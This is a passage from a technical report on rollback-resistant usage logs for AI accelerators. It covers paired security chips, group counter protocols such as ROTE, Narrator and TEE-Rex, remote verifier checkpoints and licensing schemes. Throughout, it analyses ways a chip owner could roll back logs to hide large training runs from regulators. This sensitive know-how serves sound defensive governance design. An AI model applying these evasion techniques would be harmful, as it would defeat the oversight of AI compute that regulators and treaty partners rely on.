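If the partner chip is missing, the accelerator should refuse both to sign and to compute, because an owner with smuggled chips may not need signatures. The accelerator die has to enforce this itself. Microchip's chip can hold a processor in reset until it has checked the firmware, but an owner could rewire the reset signal.

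The H100's start-up process would need to change for this. An answer on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, says that start-up begins with the external chip "if present", and that the GPU then checks its firmware again. Protecting a log would require a fuse in the accelerator that makes the external chip compulsory. The CEC would also need new firmware. Microchip's standard firmware can prove the chip's identity and sign measurements, but its list of supported commands doesn't include one for setting up a session key.

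A paired chip has the same advantages over a motherboard TPM as a separate TPM on the accelerator's board does. The maker can also program it to accept only the next number, so the log doesn't have to rely on general-purpose commands. But TPMs are standardised and available from several suppliers, whereas a paired chip with custom firmware could tie the accelerator maker to a single supplier. Nvidia coped with the CEC1712 shortage by leaving the chip off some cards, which it couldn't do if the accelerator wouldn't run without it.

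### When the partner fails

If the security chip fails, an honest owner can't use the accelerator, as with a failed RPMB, until someone authorized pairs the accelerator with a new chip. That probably means sending the board to a workshop.

Some failures do less damage. If the partner stops working while the accelerator has power, the log head is still in the accelerator's SRAM, and the root of trust can sign a final report before it shuts down. If the accelerator fails and the partner survives, the partner can sign the last log head so the verifier can close the log.

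A spare partner can reduce downtime, but it can also make the rollback attack possible again. Suppose an accelerator has partners A and B and runs if either responds. At the end of week 10, both hold the log head for that week. The owner disconnects B, runs the hidden job in week 11 with A, and then disconnects A and reconnects B. B is genuine and correctly paired, and its latest record matches S₁₀. To prevent this, the accelerator could burn a fuse that permanently retires B before continuing with A alone, but an honest owner could then lose a partner because of a loose connection.

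### Re-pairing without resetting the log

A replacement security chip has no record of the log. If the accelerator accepted any log file the owner supplied during a repair, the owner could run a forbidden job, destroy the original security chip, and give the repair shop a log file saved before the job, so that the repair reset the counter.

The accelerator should therefore accept a new partner only with a permit signed by the verifier, or by the maker on the verifier's behalf. The permit should name the accelerator, the new partner and the log head from which the log will continue. This log head should be either the last one the verifier received or the one in a signed final report. During the repair, the accelerator burns a fuse to retire the old partner, and the new partner burns a fuse to mark itself as used. The owner then can't reconnect the old partner or use the same permit to reset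 the new one.

A gap remains if nobody received a log head just before the failure. If the last one received was 30 days old, the missing entries could cover up to 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. The verifier can count all 30 days as used but still won't know what the chip computed.

Microchip has a comparable procedure for transferring ownership of a whole system. The old owner can either install the new owner's details or authorise a public key so that only its holder can take over. To protect a log, the verifier or maker would have to control these transfers, since the accelerator's owner may be the attacker.

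The same chips have a recovery mode that accepts signed replacement firmware when the existing copy is corrupt. Recovery must not erase or replace the log record, or an owner could corrupt the firmware on purpose to get rid of the record.

### What the second chip must withstand

The log is only as secure as the paired security chip, which must resist key extraction, as a TPM must, and attempts to copy and restore its memory, as an eMMC device must. Chips with embedded flash use older manufacturing processes than accelerators, so their circuits are larger and probably easier to probe or alter.

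The flash may also be easier to reach than the rest of the chip. Microchip calls the CEC173x's memory "internal SPI Flash", and SPI is the bus that usually connects separate flash chips, so the memory could be a second die in the same package. If it is, an owner who opened the package might be able to restore old contents over the wires between the dies. The partner would need a counter on its main die to detect this. If that die has only fuses, the log could again be limited to a few thousand saves.

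The owner also controls the partner chip's power supply. Running a chip outside its normal voltage or clock range can make it skip a step, such as checking that the next number is correct. Apple puts monitors in the Secure Enclave that stop its clocks when they detect unsafe conditions, and the partner chip would need the same protection.

Microchip rates the CEC173x "Enhanced-Basic" for resistance to attack, one step below the "moderate" rating of Infineon's TPM. Because every pair has its own keys, extracting one partner's key compromises only one accelerator. Tamper detection could protect the log further by erasing the partner's key when someone opens the package, but the accelerator would then no longer run.

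## ROTE and other counters kept by a group of machines

A group of machines can keep counters without the nonvolatile memory of a TPM or paired security chip, as long as enough of the machines are running at any time. Each machine keeps the others' counters in its working memory, and a machine that restarts gets its own counter back from the rest. Matetic and colleagues built ROTE on this idea to replace Intel's SGX counters. AI accelerators seem well suited to it because they already work in large groups on fast networks. But one owner can usually switch off the whole group, which would erase every copy of the counters in working memory.

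### How ROTE updates and recovers a counter

Every machine in a ROTE group runs a small SGX program, the rollback enclave. An administrator trusted by all the members sets up the group. Each rollback enclave counts the saves of every program on its machine. It also has its own counter, the only one it shares with the group.

Suppose machine A's counter is at 10 and a program on A wants to save new state.

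1. The rollback enclave on A raises the program's counter, and raises its own counter to 11.
2. It signs the new value and sends it to the other machines.
3. Each of them records 11 in its working memory and sends back an echo of the message.
4. When A has enough echoes, it returns each one to its sender.
5. Each sender checks the returned echo against its own record and sends a final confirmation.
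6. When A has enough confirmations, it accepts the new value and seals its own table of counters to disk. The program can then seal its state with the new number.

One round of messages would be enough if machines never restarted. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which presents a later design, explains that the second round is needed because machines have to recover after a restart. A machine that echoes 11 and then restarts loses its record, and an attacker could exploit that.

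After a restart, A sets up new session keys with the group and loads its sealed file from disk. It requests its counter from the other machines and compares the highest value they return with the number in the file. If someone has restored the file numbered 10, the others return 11 and A rejects the file. If the numbers match, A also collects the other machines' counters and repeats the confirmation steps before it resumes.

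Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state.

### Group size and quorum

ROTE allows for f compromised machines, whose SGX protection the attacker has broken, and u machines that are unreachable. The number of machines needed, n, and the quorum, q, are

n = f + 2u + 1

q = f + u + 1

Here n is best read as the number of machines holding A's counter, excluding A itself, because A's memory is empty after a restart. If u machines are unreachable, the remaining n − u are just enough for a quorum. Any two quorums share at least 2q − n = f + 1 machines, so at least one uncompromised machine that confirmed the last update will also answer after the restart.

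With f = 1 and u = 2, A needs six helpers, B to G, and a quorum of four. Suppose F and G are offline when A saves number 11, so B, C, D and E confirm it. When A restarts, B and C are offline and the other four answer. F and G report 10 because they missed the update, and E reports 10 because it is compromised. D reports 11, and A accepts the highest value. If every stored value carries A's signature, E can report an old number but can't forge one higher than 11.

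| Compromised (f) | Unreachable (u) | Helpers (n) | Quorum (q) | Machines shared by any two quorums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 84 | 20 | 125 | 105 | 85 |
| 10 | 494 | 999 | 505 | 11 |

### Speed

Matetic and colleagues tested groups of two to four machines on a local network, where an update took 1 to 2 milliseconds. In simulations of up to 20 machines, updates took no more than about 3 milliseconds. With two to six machines spread over distant locations, updates took hundreds of milliseconds, which is still fast enough for a log saved every few seconds. Working memory also doesn't wear out the way flash does.

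Niu and colleagues measured ROTE again with five members and 10 kilobytes of program state. An update took 4.32 milliseconds, including the time to seal and store the state. ROTE makes updates one after another, so it can make 231 a second. A TPM counter took 12.24 milliseconds in the same test.

### Narrator

ROTE raises the counter before the program stores its state, so a crash between the two steps can lock out an honest user. *Chimera* (2026), a paper on recovery in replicated systems, calls the choice of which step comes first the "inc-store consistency dilemma". Narrator stores a hash of the state and the next request instead of a number. After a crash, the program can repeat the recorded request, as in Memoir. For an accelerator, the log head would replace this hash.

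Narrator also replaces the trusted administrator with a blockchain, a public record that many parties maintain and nobody can rewrite. One member, acting as leader, checks that the others run the right software and sends everyone the full list of public keys. Each member then searches the blockchain for an earlier entry from its own machine and stops if it finds one. Otherwise, it posts an entry with a hash of the key list and waits for proof that the blockchain has accepted it. This keeps the operator from starting a second group on the same machines and giving it a different history. A member that crashes during this step can never join. Niu and colleagues left the blockchain out of their tests because the group uses it only once.

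An accelerator could get the same protection by burning one fuse when it joins a group. The chip's maker or the verifier should sign the list of members, because an owner acting as administrator could put the same chip in two groups.

Niu and colleagues also found a flaw in ROTE's restart procedure that lets an attacker create two groups running side by side. The procedure assumed that the machines readmitting a returning member still belonged to the main group. In Narrator, each machine first checks that it can reach enough of the others, at least two in a group of five.

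With five members, Narrator made 5,880 updates a second by handling them in batches of 60, and each update took 3 to 8 milliseconds. Without batches, it was no faster than ROTE. The tests ran on four desktop computers, so two of the five members shared one, and the network had an artificial delay of about a millisecond. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, typical between cities, an update took 45 to 50 milliseconds.

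If more than two of the five members are down at once, the group stops permanently, because restarted members can't rejoin without a quorum. Niu and colleagues accept this because customers would notice the stoppage and no program would resume from an old state.

### Changing the membership

If a group's membership is fixed, the number of working members falls as machines fail. For example, if a cluster starts with 1,000 chips and 5% of that original number fail each year, 250 are gone after five years. A quorum rule that allowed for 494 unreachable helpers at the start can then tolerate only 244 more.

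*Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) lets a cloud provider replace group members at any time without weakening the protection, even if the provider is dishonest. Ordinary cloud storage holds the full record, an append-only list. The group members, called endorsers, keep only a short summary of the list's latest entry in working memory, and they have no command for going back to an earlier entry. To check its state, a program sends a nonce, which the endorsers sign together with the summary. The program accepts the answer if a quorum has signed it.

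A change of members is safe only if the old members stop accepting updates before the new ones start, and the new ones start from a record signed by a quorum of the old ones. Otherwise an owner could replace the chips that hold the latest log heads with chips that never received them.

Angel and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that Nimble's core protocol is safe. With in-memory storage, Nimble handled 50,000 requests a second, each taking about 3 milliseconds. With Microsoft's Azure Table storage, writes fell to about 3,000 a second and took 30 milliseconds each. Nimble leaves physical attacks out of scope, on the grounds that cloud customers already accept that risk. An accelerator's owner has physical access to the chips, so a log needs to tolerate some number of compromised members, like ROTE's f.

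### Marking restarted members

Protocols that copy data to several machines to survive crashes usually assume that a restarted machine still has its latest data. *RR* (Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, 2023) adapts two of these protocols to machines whose storage someone may have rolled back. The main change is that a member that has just restarted flags its answers as suspicious until it has checked its data against the other members' data. A reader has to collect more answers as the number of suspicious ones grows.

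Let M be the largest number of members that an attacker could roll back, F the number that may be temporarily unreachable, and s the number of suspicious answers. Then

group size = max(M, F) + F + 1

members that must confirm a write = max(M, F) + 1

answers needed for a read = F + min(s, M) + 1

Dinis and colleagues give an example with ten members in four data centres. One provider runs two centres with two members each, and two other providers each run one centre with three members. Any one centre can fail, so F is 3. A dishonest provider could roll back all its members together, so M is 4, the most that any one provider controls. The minimum group size is therefore eight, so ten members are enough.

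In tests with M and F both set to 2, the adapted storage protocol handled about 110,000 writes and 200,000 reads a second, as fast as the ordinary version. A protocol that tolerates arbitrary misbehaviour handled about 2,000 writes and 30,000 reads a second. The adapted protocol can be faster because a rolled-back machine still runs the right program, although it starts from old data.

### How many extra members rollback requires

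Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, proved the exact minimum for a group that stores a shared value. Suppose at most k members fail in any way, r of these failures are rollbacks, and b honest members restart at some point with their storage intact. A protocol that is always correct and always finishes exists if and only if

n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1

With no rollbacks, the group needs 2k + 1 members to tolerate k failures, which is the usual majority rule. If two members may fail, one of them by rollback, and three honest members may restart, the group needs six members instead of five.

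When r is no larger than b, the group needs as many extra members to tolerate a rolled-back machine as to tolerate one that sends false messages. Decentralized Thoughts (2023), a blog on distributed computing, gives a related argument about attackers who can only reset machines to their initial state. The attacker lets a machine work with one part of the group, resets it, and then lets it work with another part. The machine runs the correct program throughout, but it takes part in two conflicting histories.

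If few honest members ever restart, the group can ignore every member that has restarted, so it doesn't matter whose storage is old. This is why b appears in the formula, and b also affects how many members need storage. In the example, a group of six or seven needs ordinary, unprotected storage on at least six members, while a group of eight needs no storage.

Keshavarzi and colleagues also consider groups in which any number of members may be rolled back, as long as this doesn't happen too often. If d members may fail permanently and c may crash at least once, the group needs d + c + 1 members. More than c may crash if the crashes are far enough apart, which for their protocol, TEE-Rex, means more than 12 times the longest message delay. If that delay is 10 milliseconds, 1,000 chips could restart one after another in about two minutes.

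Bringing a restarted member up to date is the hard part. Suppose B, C and D hold A's counter and any two of them form a quorum. A sends them the number 11. D records it, confirms it and restarts before the message reaches B or C. Both still report 10, so D goes back to 10. Then C receives 11 and confirms it. A now has two confirmations and treats the save as complete. But if A restarts and gets replies only from B and D, a quorum reports 10 even though A had completed save 11.

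TEE-Rex prevents this by giving each member a number that rises at every restart. When D contacts C after restarting, C records D's new number and sends it to A along with C's own confirmation. A then discards D's confirmation because it predates the restart. Keshavarzi and colleagues found safety bugs in some earlier recovery protocols, so an accelerator maker should start from a proven protocol rather than invent one.

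### A cluster of 1,000 chips with one owner

Suppose 1,000 of the example accelerators keep each other's log heads in SRAM under ROTE's rules. Each chip has 999 helpers. To tolerate ten compromised chips and 494 unreachable ones, the quorum must be 505. At 40 bytes a record, each chip needs about 40 kilobytes to hold the others' log heads. If every chip saves hourly, the cluster sends about four million short messages an hour, or 1,100 a second, a trivial load for the network.

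This protects a single chip well. If the owner restores S₁₀ on one accelerator, the others report the log head for week 11 and the chip rejects the file. The owner can't get around this by controlling the network either. They can keep an update from reaching 494 chips, but those chips and ten compromised ones are still one short of a quorum. A chip smuggled out of the cluster can't contact a quorum, so it stops.

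The owner can defeat the scheme by cutting the power to all 1,000 chips, which erases every copy of the week-11 log heads, and then restoring the week-10 file on every drive. If the chips may rebuild their tables from these files, all 1,000 tables will show week 10 as the latest. The owner has then erased the record of up to 6 × 10²³ operations, about 6% of a 10²⁵-operation training run, and left no evidence on the chips. If the chips instead wait for a quorum that has kept running, as Narrator and TEE-Rex do, the cluster never starts again, even if the owner is honest and the power failed by accident.

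ROTE's guarantee does not help here because the one case it excludes is a reset of every machine. *TeeDAO* (2026), which combines different kinds of trusted execution environments (TEEs), likewise notes that members can preserve each other's freshness only "when not all TEEs are crashed". A reset of the whole group, which ROTE's designers could regard as an extreme event, is routine maintenance for someone who owns all the machines.

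A better protocol can't solve this. Keshavarzi and colleagues showed at DISC 2025 that a group in which 1,000 members may crash together needs at least 1,001 members. So at least one member has to stay up when the owner's chips go down, or have memory that survives the crash.

### Members under other owners

Four companies with 250 chips each could form a joint group of 1,000. If any one company's chips may be offline, F is 250 and the group can require at most 750 members to confirm a write. If one company then restarts all its chips with old files, at least 500 chips elsewhere still hold the latest log heads. Two companies acting together control 500 chips, so they can't erase a record that 750 hold, but three companies control 750 and could erase it.

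This calculation assumes that the chips still run the right program. If one company had extracted the keys from all 250 of its chips, those chips could give false answers as well as old ones. For that case, ROTE's formula gives a quorum of 625 out of 999 helpers, so the group would still work with 374 unreachable.

The companies must not share an interest in cheating. Rival companies in one country might want to hide the same kind of training from a regulator. Two rival governments under a treaty have better reason to keep honest records of each other's chips, but each would worry that the other could stop its cluster by refusing to answer. Members also learn when each other's chips restart and how often they save, even though a log head doesn't reveal the log's contents.

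Identical chips also share design flaws. If an owner finds a way to extract the keys from one chip, the same method may work on hundreds, and an allowance of ten compromised members would then be far too small. Using hardware from different makers reduces this risk.

### A few nodes held by the verifier

Adding outside members to the owner's 1,000 chips works badly if every member counts equally. With M = 1,000 and F = 2, the formulas of Dinis and colleagues give a group of 1,003 members, including three outsiders, and every write needs 1,001 confirmations. After a full shutdown all 1,000 chips are suspicious, so a read needs answers from all 1,003 members, and one dead chip would keep the cluster from starting.

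The owner's chips are better left out of the quorum. The verifier could run five small servers in different places and require three of them to confirm each save. If all 1,000 chips then lose power together, each can recover its latest log head from any three servers. Two servers can be offline at any time. If every chip saves hourly, the servers receive about one update every four seconds. Saving every minute raises this to about 17 updates a second, which is still well within ROTE's speed. Saving every second would require batching the updates, as in Narrator.

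These servers do the same job as a single remote verifier that collects log heads, but the chips can keep working when one server is down.

An owner may not want to depend on one verifier's servers to restart its machines. In a cluster of seven servers with a quorum of five, three parties could hold two servers each and a neutral party could hold the seventh. Blocking the cluster or helping the owner roll it back would each take three servers, so no single party could do either.

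A public blockchain could also serve as the outside member. The cluster could combine its 1,000 log heads into one hash and post it every hour. At the average Bitcoin fee of $1.60 that Niu and colleagues quote for 2022, this would cost about $70,000 over five years, a small sum for a cluster of this size. They prefer blockchains in which a fixed committee confirms each entry, because a recent entry on Bitcoin can still disappear. The owner controls what the chips see of the outside world, so it could show them an old copy of the blockchain. To prevent this, each chip should post a nonce when it starts and accept only a copy that contains the nonce.

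### Members with lasting counters

The owner's own machines can be enough if some of them have memory that survives a power cut and that the owner can't roll back. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators with eight per server has 125 servers, most of which probably already have a TPM. Each TPM could protect one hash that covers all 1,000 log heads. With hourly saves, the TPMs' memory would easily last five years.

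The number of TPMs the owner must defeat depends on the size of the quorum. With five protected servers and a quorum of three, the owner could withhold an update from two servers and would then have to defeat only one TPM to get three matching old answers. With all 125 servers and a quorum of 105, the owner could withhold an update from 20 servers but would have to defeat 85 TPMs. The cluster would still run with up to 20 servers out of service.

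This is cheaper than giving every accelerator its own security chip, and it could work for accelerators already in use if their firmware can be updated. But an owner with a laboratory could roll back all 1,000 accelerators by defeating 85 TPMs rather than 1,000 paired chips. The weaknesses of motherboard TPMs also remain, so an owner could stop the cluster by deleting the counters or wearing out the memory on 21 servers.

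### Planned shutdowns

For firmware updates, the owner can restart the cluster in parts. With a quorum of 505, the owner could restart the chips in three batches of about 333, letting each batch recover its log heads before restarting the next. The group then never loses its record and needs no outside help.

This isn't possible when the whole building loses power or the cluster moves. Before a planned shutdown, the chips could save their final log heads with the verifier and later resume from them, but a dishonest owner would skip this step and cut the power. A group without outside members or counters that survive a power loss therefore has to treat every sudden full shutdown as a possible rollback and wait for the verifier's permission to restart.

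Even so, the group saves the verifier a lot of work. If each of the 1,000 chips restarts weekly, there are 52,000 restarts a year. As long as the restarts are spread out, the group can check nearly all of them itself, leaving the verifier only the few full shutdowns. The amount of computation the owner can hide at each shutdown depends on the age of the last log heads sent outside the cluster. If the chips send them out daily, the owner can hide at most 8.6 × 10²² operations across the whole cluster, a little under 1% of a 10²⁵-operation run.

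### Isolated networks

Some owners keep their clusters off the internet, for example to protect model weights or military work. The verifier's five servers would then have to be inside the owner's building. The verifier could install them in sealed cases, but the owner would still control their electricity, so they would need memory that survives a power cut. This is easy to provide because small servers can use older chips with embedded flash. The group would also need to tolerate tampering with some of its servers. If it had seven servers and a quorum of five, the owner would have to defeat three of them.

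A one-way link out of the building would let the verifier keep every log head. But the chips couldn't receive replies, so they couldn't refuse an old file at start-up, and the verifier would discover the rollback only afterwards.

An owner might also split a cluster and claim that each part is an isolated network. With a quorum of 505 of 999 helpers, two halves of 500 chips would both stop. If the owner splits the cluster 600 to 400, only the larger part continues. To let the smaller part run separately, the verifier would have to approve a new list of members, and the chips would have to carry their latest log heads into the new group.

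## Detecting rollback by reporting to a remote verifier

The verifier's database is the simplest place to keep a log head out of the owner's reach. If each accelerator regularly reports its log head to the verifier, nothing on the owner's premises has to store it through a power cut. But a report protects only the entries made before it, so the owner can still erase newer ones. The protection therefore depends on how often the chips report and what happens when one stops reporting.

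### The checkpoint protocol

A checkpoint is a signed log head and entry count that the verifier has received and kept. Suppose a chip's last checkpoint, from the end of week 10, has an entry count of 100 and the log head h₁₀₀. A week later, the verifier requests a new one.

1. The verifier sends a nonce.
2. The root of trust signs the nonce together with the entry count, now 110, and the log head, h₁₁₀.
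3. The owner passes this on, along with entries 101 to 110.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It then starts from its own copy of h₁₀₀, adds the ten entries to the chain and compares the result with h₁₁₀. If they match, h₁₁₀ becomes the new checkpoint.

Suppose the owner now restores S₁₀, which takes the chip back to entry 100. If the chip adds eight entries in week 12, it reports a count of 108, which is lower than the 110 the verifier already holds. The owner could wait until the count reaches, say, 115. But entries 111 to 115 must then lead from h₁₁₀ to the reported head, and they don't, because the restored chip wrote different entries in places 101 to 110. To find entries that do, the owner would have to break the hash function.

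If the owner restores S₁₀ before the week-11 report, the verifier has never received h₁₁₀, so it will accept a log that continues from h₁₀₀ with different entries. This lets the owner erase entries without detection, but only those added since the last checkpoint.

Some processors can already sign such a report. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the trusted execution environment in AMD's server processors, describes hardware-signed reports that include data the protected program chooses at the time of the report, which could be a nonce and a log head. Ansari thinks signed reports from AI accelerators still need research and development before they are good enough for governance.

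The reporting channel is more developed. Nvidia now offers Fleet Intelligence, a service in which data-centre GPUs sign measurements of their firmware and configuration and a remote server checks them daily or on demand. The signed checks work on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, which includes the H100. Reporting a usage log this way would require one more field in the signed data and a chip that keeps the log.

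At 40 bytes per record, the latest checkpoints for 100,000 chips would take only 4 megabytes. The verifier must also protect these records from its own faults. If it restored a week-old backup, it would lose a week of checkpoints for every owner. Keeping the records on several servers that use a quorum would prevent this.

The protocol also depends on the signing key staying secure. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access might extract such keys, and propose identifying each GPU by small hardware differences instead. In small tests, their method re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. A fingerprint could identify the responding chip, but it wouldn't authenticate the log head.

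### How much can vanish between reports

At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 10,000 chips perform 8.64 × 10²³ operations a day and reach 10²⁵ in 11.6 days. A gap of about 12 days between checkpoints is therefore enough to hide a training run of that size. This assumes the chips always run at full speed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a more realistic formula for cloud providers, which multiplies peak speed by utilisation, active seconds and the number of accelerators. At 40% utilisation, the same run would take 29 days.

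That report suggests that cloud providers submit each customer's total computation twice a year, calculated from billing and usage records. The last row of the table shows the effect of using the same interval for chip logs.

| Time between reports | Operations 10,000 chips could hide with one rollback | Rollbacks per chip to hide 10²⁵ | Chips that could hide 10²⁵ with one rollback each |
|---|---|---|---|
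| One hour | 3.6 × 10²² | 278 | 2.8 million |
| One day | 8.6 × 10²³ | 12 | 116,000 |
| One week | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 16,500 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1 | 3,900 |
| Six months | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 630 |

Frequent reports limit how much work each rollback can hide, but an owner can roll back again after every report. With hourly reports, 278 rollbacks in a row could still hide 10²⁵ operations. Frequent reports do make this look more suspicious, because every rollback needs a restart. A chip that normally restarts once a week would be restarting every hour for 12 days while its log showed almost no work. With monthly reports, the owner needs only one restart, which nobody would notice.

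The verifier can tell which intervals between reports contain a restart. At start-up, the root of trust picks a random session number, keeps it in SRAM and includes it in every report. If two consecutive reports have the same session number, the chip stayed on between them, so the owner can't have rolled back its log. With hourly reports and weekly restarts, this rules out rollback in 167 of the 168 intervals in a week.

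With hourly reports, an owner who never exceeded the usual 260 restarts could hide at most 260 hours of work per chip over five years. For 10,000 chips, that is 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, just under 10²⁵. With daily reports, the owner could hide 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations using the same number of restarts. Hourly reporting therefore seems a sensible minimum for a fleet of this size. The verifier also needs to set a deadline for replies, because an owner who can take ten minutes to reply can hide up to 70 minutes of work per restart instead of 60.

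### Waiting for an acknowledgement

One version of Shavit's scheme leaves almost nothing to roll back. Each time a chip freezes to hash the neural network in its memory, it signs the hash and sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and it can't resume until the server acknowledges the hash. The server has to sign the acknowledgement and identify the hash in it, or the chip's owner could forge one.

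The delay is acceptable. If each of 10,000 chips logs a hash every ten days on average, the cluster sends 1,000 hashes a day. Even if every acknowledgement holds up the whole training run for a tenth of a second, the run loses 100 seconds a day, or about 0.1% of its time, plus the time the chips take to compute the hashes.

The scheme assumes that a frozen chip eventually delivers its hash. If the chip loses power while it waits, the hash disappears from working memory and the server has no record of it. An owner who exploited this would have to restart a chip somewhere in the cluster every 86 seconds, which would probably stall a synchronised training run. If chips have to report each restart, the verifier would also receive far more of these reports than normal.

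### Certificates that have to add up

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers chips that sign a certificate for each job, describing the models, data and code involved. The owner could hide a job by withholding its certificate, and the paper lists several ways to prevent this.

One way to detect missing certificates is for the chip to securely store a count of all the certificates it has produced or is producing. The chip signs the count together with a nonce. If the count is 12 and the owner has handed over 11 certificates, one is missing. The count includes unfinished certificates because otherwise an owner could keep a job out of the count by interrupting it just before the end. On a chip without non-volatile memory, the count is stored in the sealed file, so restoring an older file also restores an older count. The count is therefore reliable only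 up to the last checkpoint. The certificates could also be kept in continuously powered memory.

Compute accounting can detect rollback without relying on the chip's memory. Each certificate records how much computation a job used, for example in chip-hours. The verifier separately estimates the fleet's total from the number of chips and how long they were running, and the certificates must add up to that total. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes 2.8 million of them, so erasing its record would leave 39% of the month's chip-hours unaccounted for.

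The method gets weaker as the fleet grows. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes only 3.9% of the month and could be mistaken for ordinary idle time. The stated hours must also be accurate. Baker and colleagues point out that running a chip above its normal clock speed would fit more work into each hour than the certificate shows.

Finally, chips could periodically send their certificates to the verifier and limit their own functions if no confirmation arrives in time. A missed report would then affect the owner immediately.

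### Starting with no allowance

Petrie's designs require a chip to get authorisation from a regulator before it operates. The firmware-based design normally counts licence IDs in fuses, but Petrie also describes a fallback for chips without secure non-volatile memory. At start-up, the chip generates a request containing random data, and the owner forwards it to the regulator. If the regulator has already approved the chip, the regulator can sign the request immediately. The chip can then perform a set number of operations before it must generate another request.

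The main security blocks in the later design also start with no allowance and need a licence for a fresh nonce. According to Petrie, the nonce can be 128 bits long, so even after trillions of licences, a new nonce has only about a one in 10²⁵ chance of matching an old one. The chip has no stored balance to restore, because the regulator keeps the record of the licences it has issued.

This protects the total amount of work, but not the log's description of that work. One exchange can cover both the allowance and the log. When a chip starts, the verifier could sign the chip's nonce together with the new allowance and the latest checkpoint. The chip would then load a sealed file only if the owner could supply the entries that link the checkpoint to that file. If no such file existed, the chip could continue the log from the checkpoint and record that entries might be missing. An honest owner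 who lost the file in a crash would therefore not be locked out, whereas a bare counter could lock them out.

A remote verifier can also restore unused allowance after a power cut, whereas a chip that relies on a fuse counter loses the rest of its licence each time. Suppose a chip reports 19 hours of allowance remaining, then loses power and requests a new licence 40 minutes after the report. It can't have worked for more than 40 minutes since reporting, so the verifier can restore the other 18 hours and 20 minutes.

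### Clients that remember for the server

The record can be spread across several parties instead of being held by a single verifier. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol in which the customers of a cloud service detect rollback together. The service runs in a trusted execution environment and links all its operations in a hash chain. Each customer stores only the number and hash of its own latest operation.

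Suppose Alice's latest operation was number 50. The service reaches number 60, and then the cloud provider restarts it from a copy made at number 45. Alice's next request carries the number 50 and its hash. The restored service has an older number on record for Alice, so it detects the mismatch and halts. Bob, whose latest operation was number 44, would notice nothing. The service detects the rollback only when a client who has used it since the copy was made sends another request.

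A dishonest provider could also run two copies and keep Alice on one and Bob on the other. Neither would see an inconsistency, but the provider could never put them back on the same copy, because each would carry a hash that the other copy doesn't recognise. To help clients notice such a fork, the service sends each of them the number of the latest operation that a majority of clients is known to have seen. If that number stops rising, a client may be on a copy with too few others to form a majority.

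An ordinary crash can look like a rollback if the service saves an operation but loses power before replying. The service therefore stores its last reply to each client and resends it when the client repeats the request and marks it as a retry.

The protocol adds 45 bytes to each request and 46 to each reply. Brandenburger and colleagues tested it on a simple database in Intel SGX, with up to 32 clients and an equal mix of reads and writes. With requests in batches, the database ran at 72% to 98% of its speed without rollback detection. When it had to finish writing to disk before replying, the range was 71% to 75%. A version that waited 60 milliseconds for a simulated hardware counter at each operation completed about 12 operations a second, and the batched protocol was 96 to 2,063 times as fast.

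The protocol assumes that all clients are honest and trust each other, which doesn't hold when the accelerator's owner is also its user. But many accelerators are rented out, and if every customer kept the log head from the end of its job, each job would act as a checkpoint for everything before it. An owner would then have to do any hidden work, and restart the chip to erase it, between two customers' jobs. On a chip that only its owner uses, the verifier and the chip maker could act as the clients, as long as they compare what they receive.

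### Restores that the log records

Owners also have good reasons to restore an earlier state, such as a faulty software release or a corrupted file. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) object in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that earlier rollback protection treats every such restore as an attack. Their system, Rebound, saves a restore as a new version. If version 8 of a program is faulty and an administrator returns to version 5, Rebound creates version 9 with the contents of version 5 and a pointer to version 5. A tamper-evident log records who requested the change and why.

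Rebound can also mark an old version as barred from being restored, for example because it has a security flaw. One hash covers the versions, their barred status and the log, so an attacker can't restore a barred version by hiding the record that barred it. Someone with the right to order restores can still misuse that right, but can't hide the misuse.

Burke and colleagues tested Rebound on systems that build and release software. It added less than a second to simple builds and about ten seconds to a 220-second build of the SQLite database. An authorised restore took about 20 seconds, less than a second longer than without Rebound.

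An accelerator's owner should be able to restore almost everything except the log. Owners routinely go back to earlier model weights when training goes wrong. If the log's latest entry is 120, the restore becomes entry 121, with a pointer to the saved state it used, and the chain continues from h₁₂₀. This brings back the old weights and keeps the record of the work done since they were saved.

Rebound still needs trusted memory, because it ties its latest hash to a monotonic counter in a TPM, another security module or an outside counter service. An accelerator without such a counter could use the verifier's checkpoint instead, but anything Rebound recorded since the last report would be as exposed to rollback as other log entries from that period.

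### What a gap can mean

The verifier can infer very little from a missing report, but the next report narrows down the explanations. If the chip returns with the same session number and a log that extends the checkpoint, only the connection failed, and the log covers the whole gap. If it returns with a new session number and few new entries, the owner may say that the power was off. The verifier can't check this claim from the log, but it might be able to from electricity meters, since 10,000 working accelerators use a noticeable amount of power. Baker and colleagues propose meters and other sensors as a separate check on total use.

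A disk failure alone does not explain a rollback, because the chip holds its log head in SRAM while it has power and can still report the correct one. For the log to go backwards, the chip must also lose power before its next report. Even then, the verifier still has the checkpoint, so only later entries are in doubt.

The excuse also covers only a few chips at a time. If eight accelerators share a drive and report daily, one drive failure could hide up to 6.9 × 10²⁰ operations. An owner would need about 14,500 such failures to hide 10²⁵ operations, or nearly 12 for each of the 1,250 drives in a cluster of 10,000 chips. With monthly reports, about 480 failures would be enough, but more than a third of the drives would still have to fail in one month. An owner who keeps all 10,000 logs on one storage system has a more plausible excuse, because a single fault could destroy them all. The verifier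 should therefore require a second copy elsewhere or accept encrypted copies of the entries with each report.

### Why detection needs a consequence

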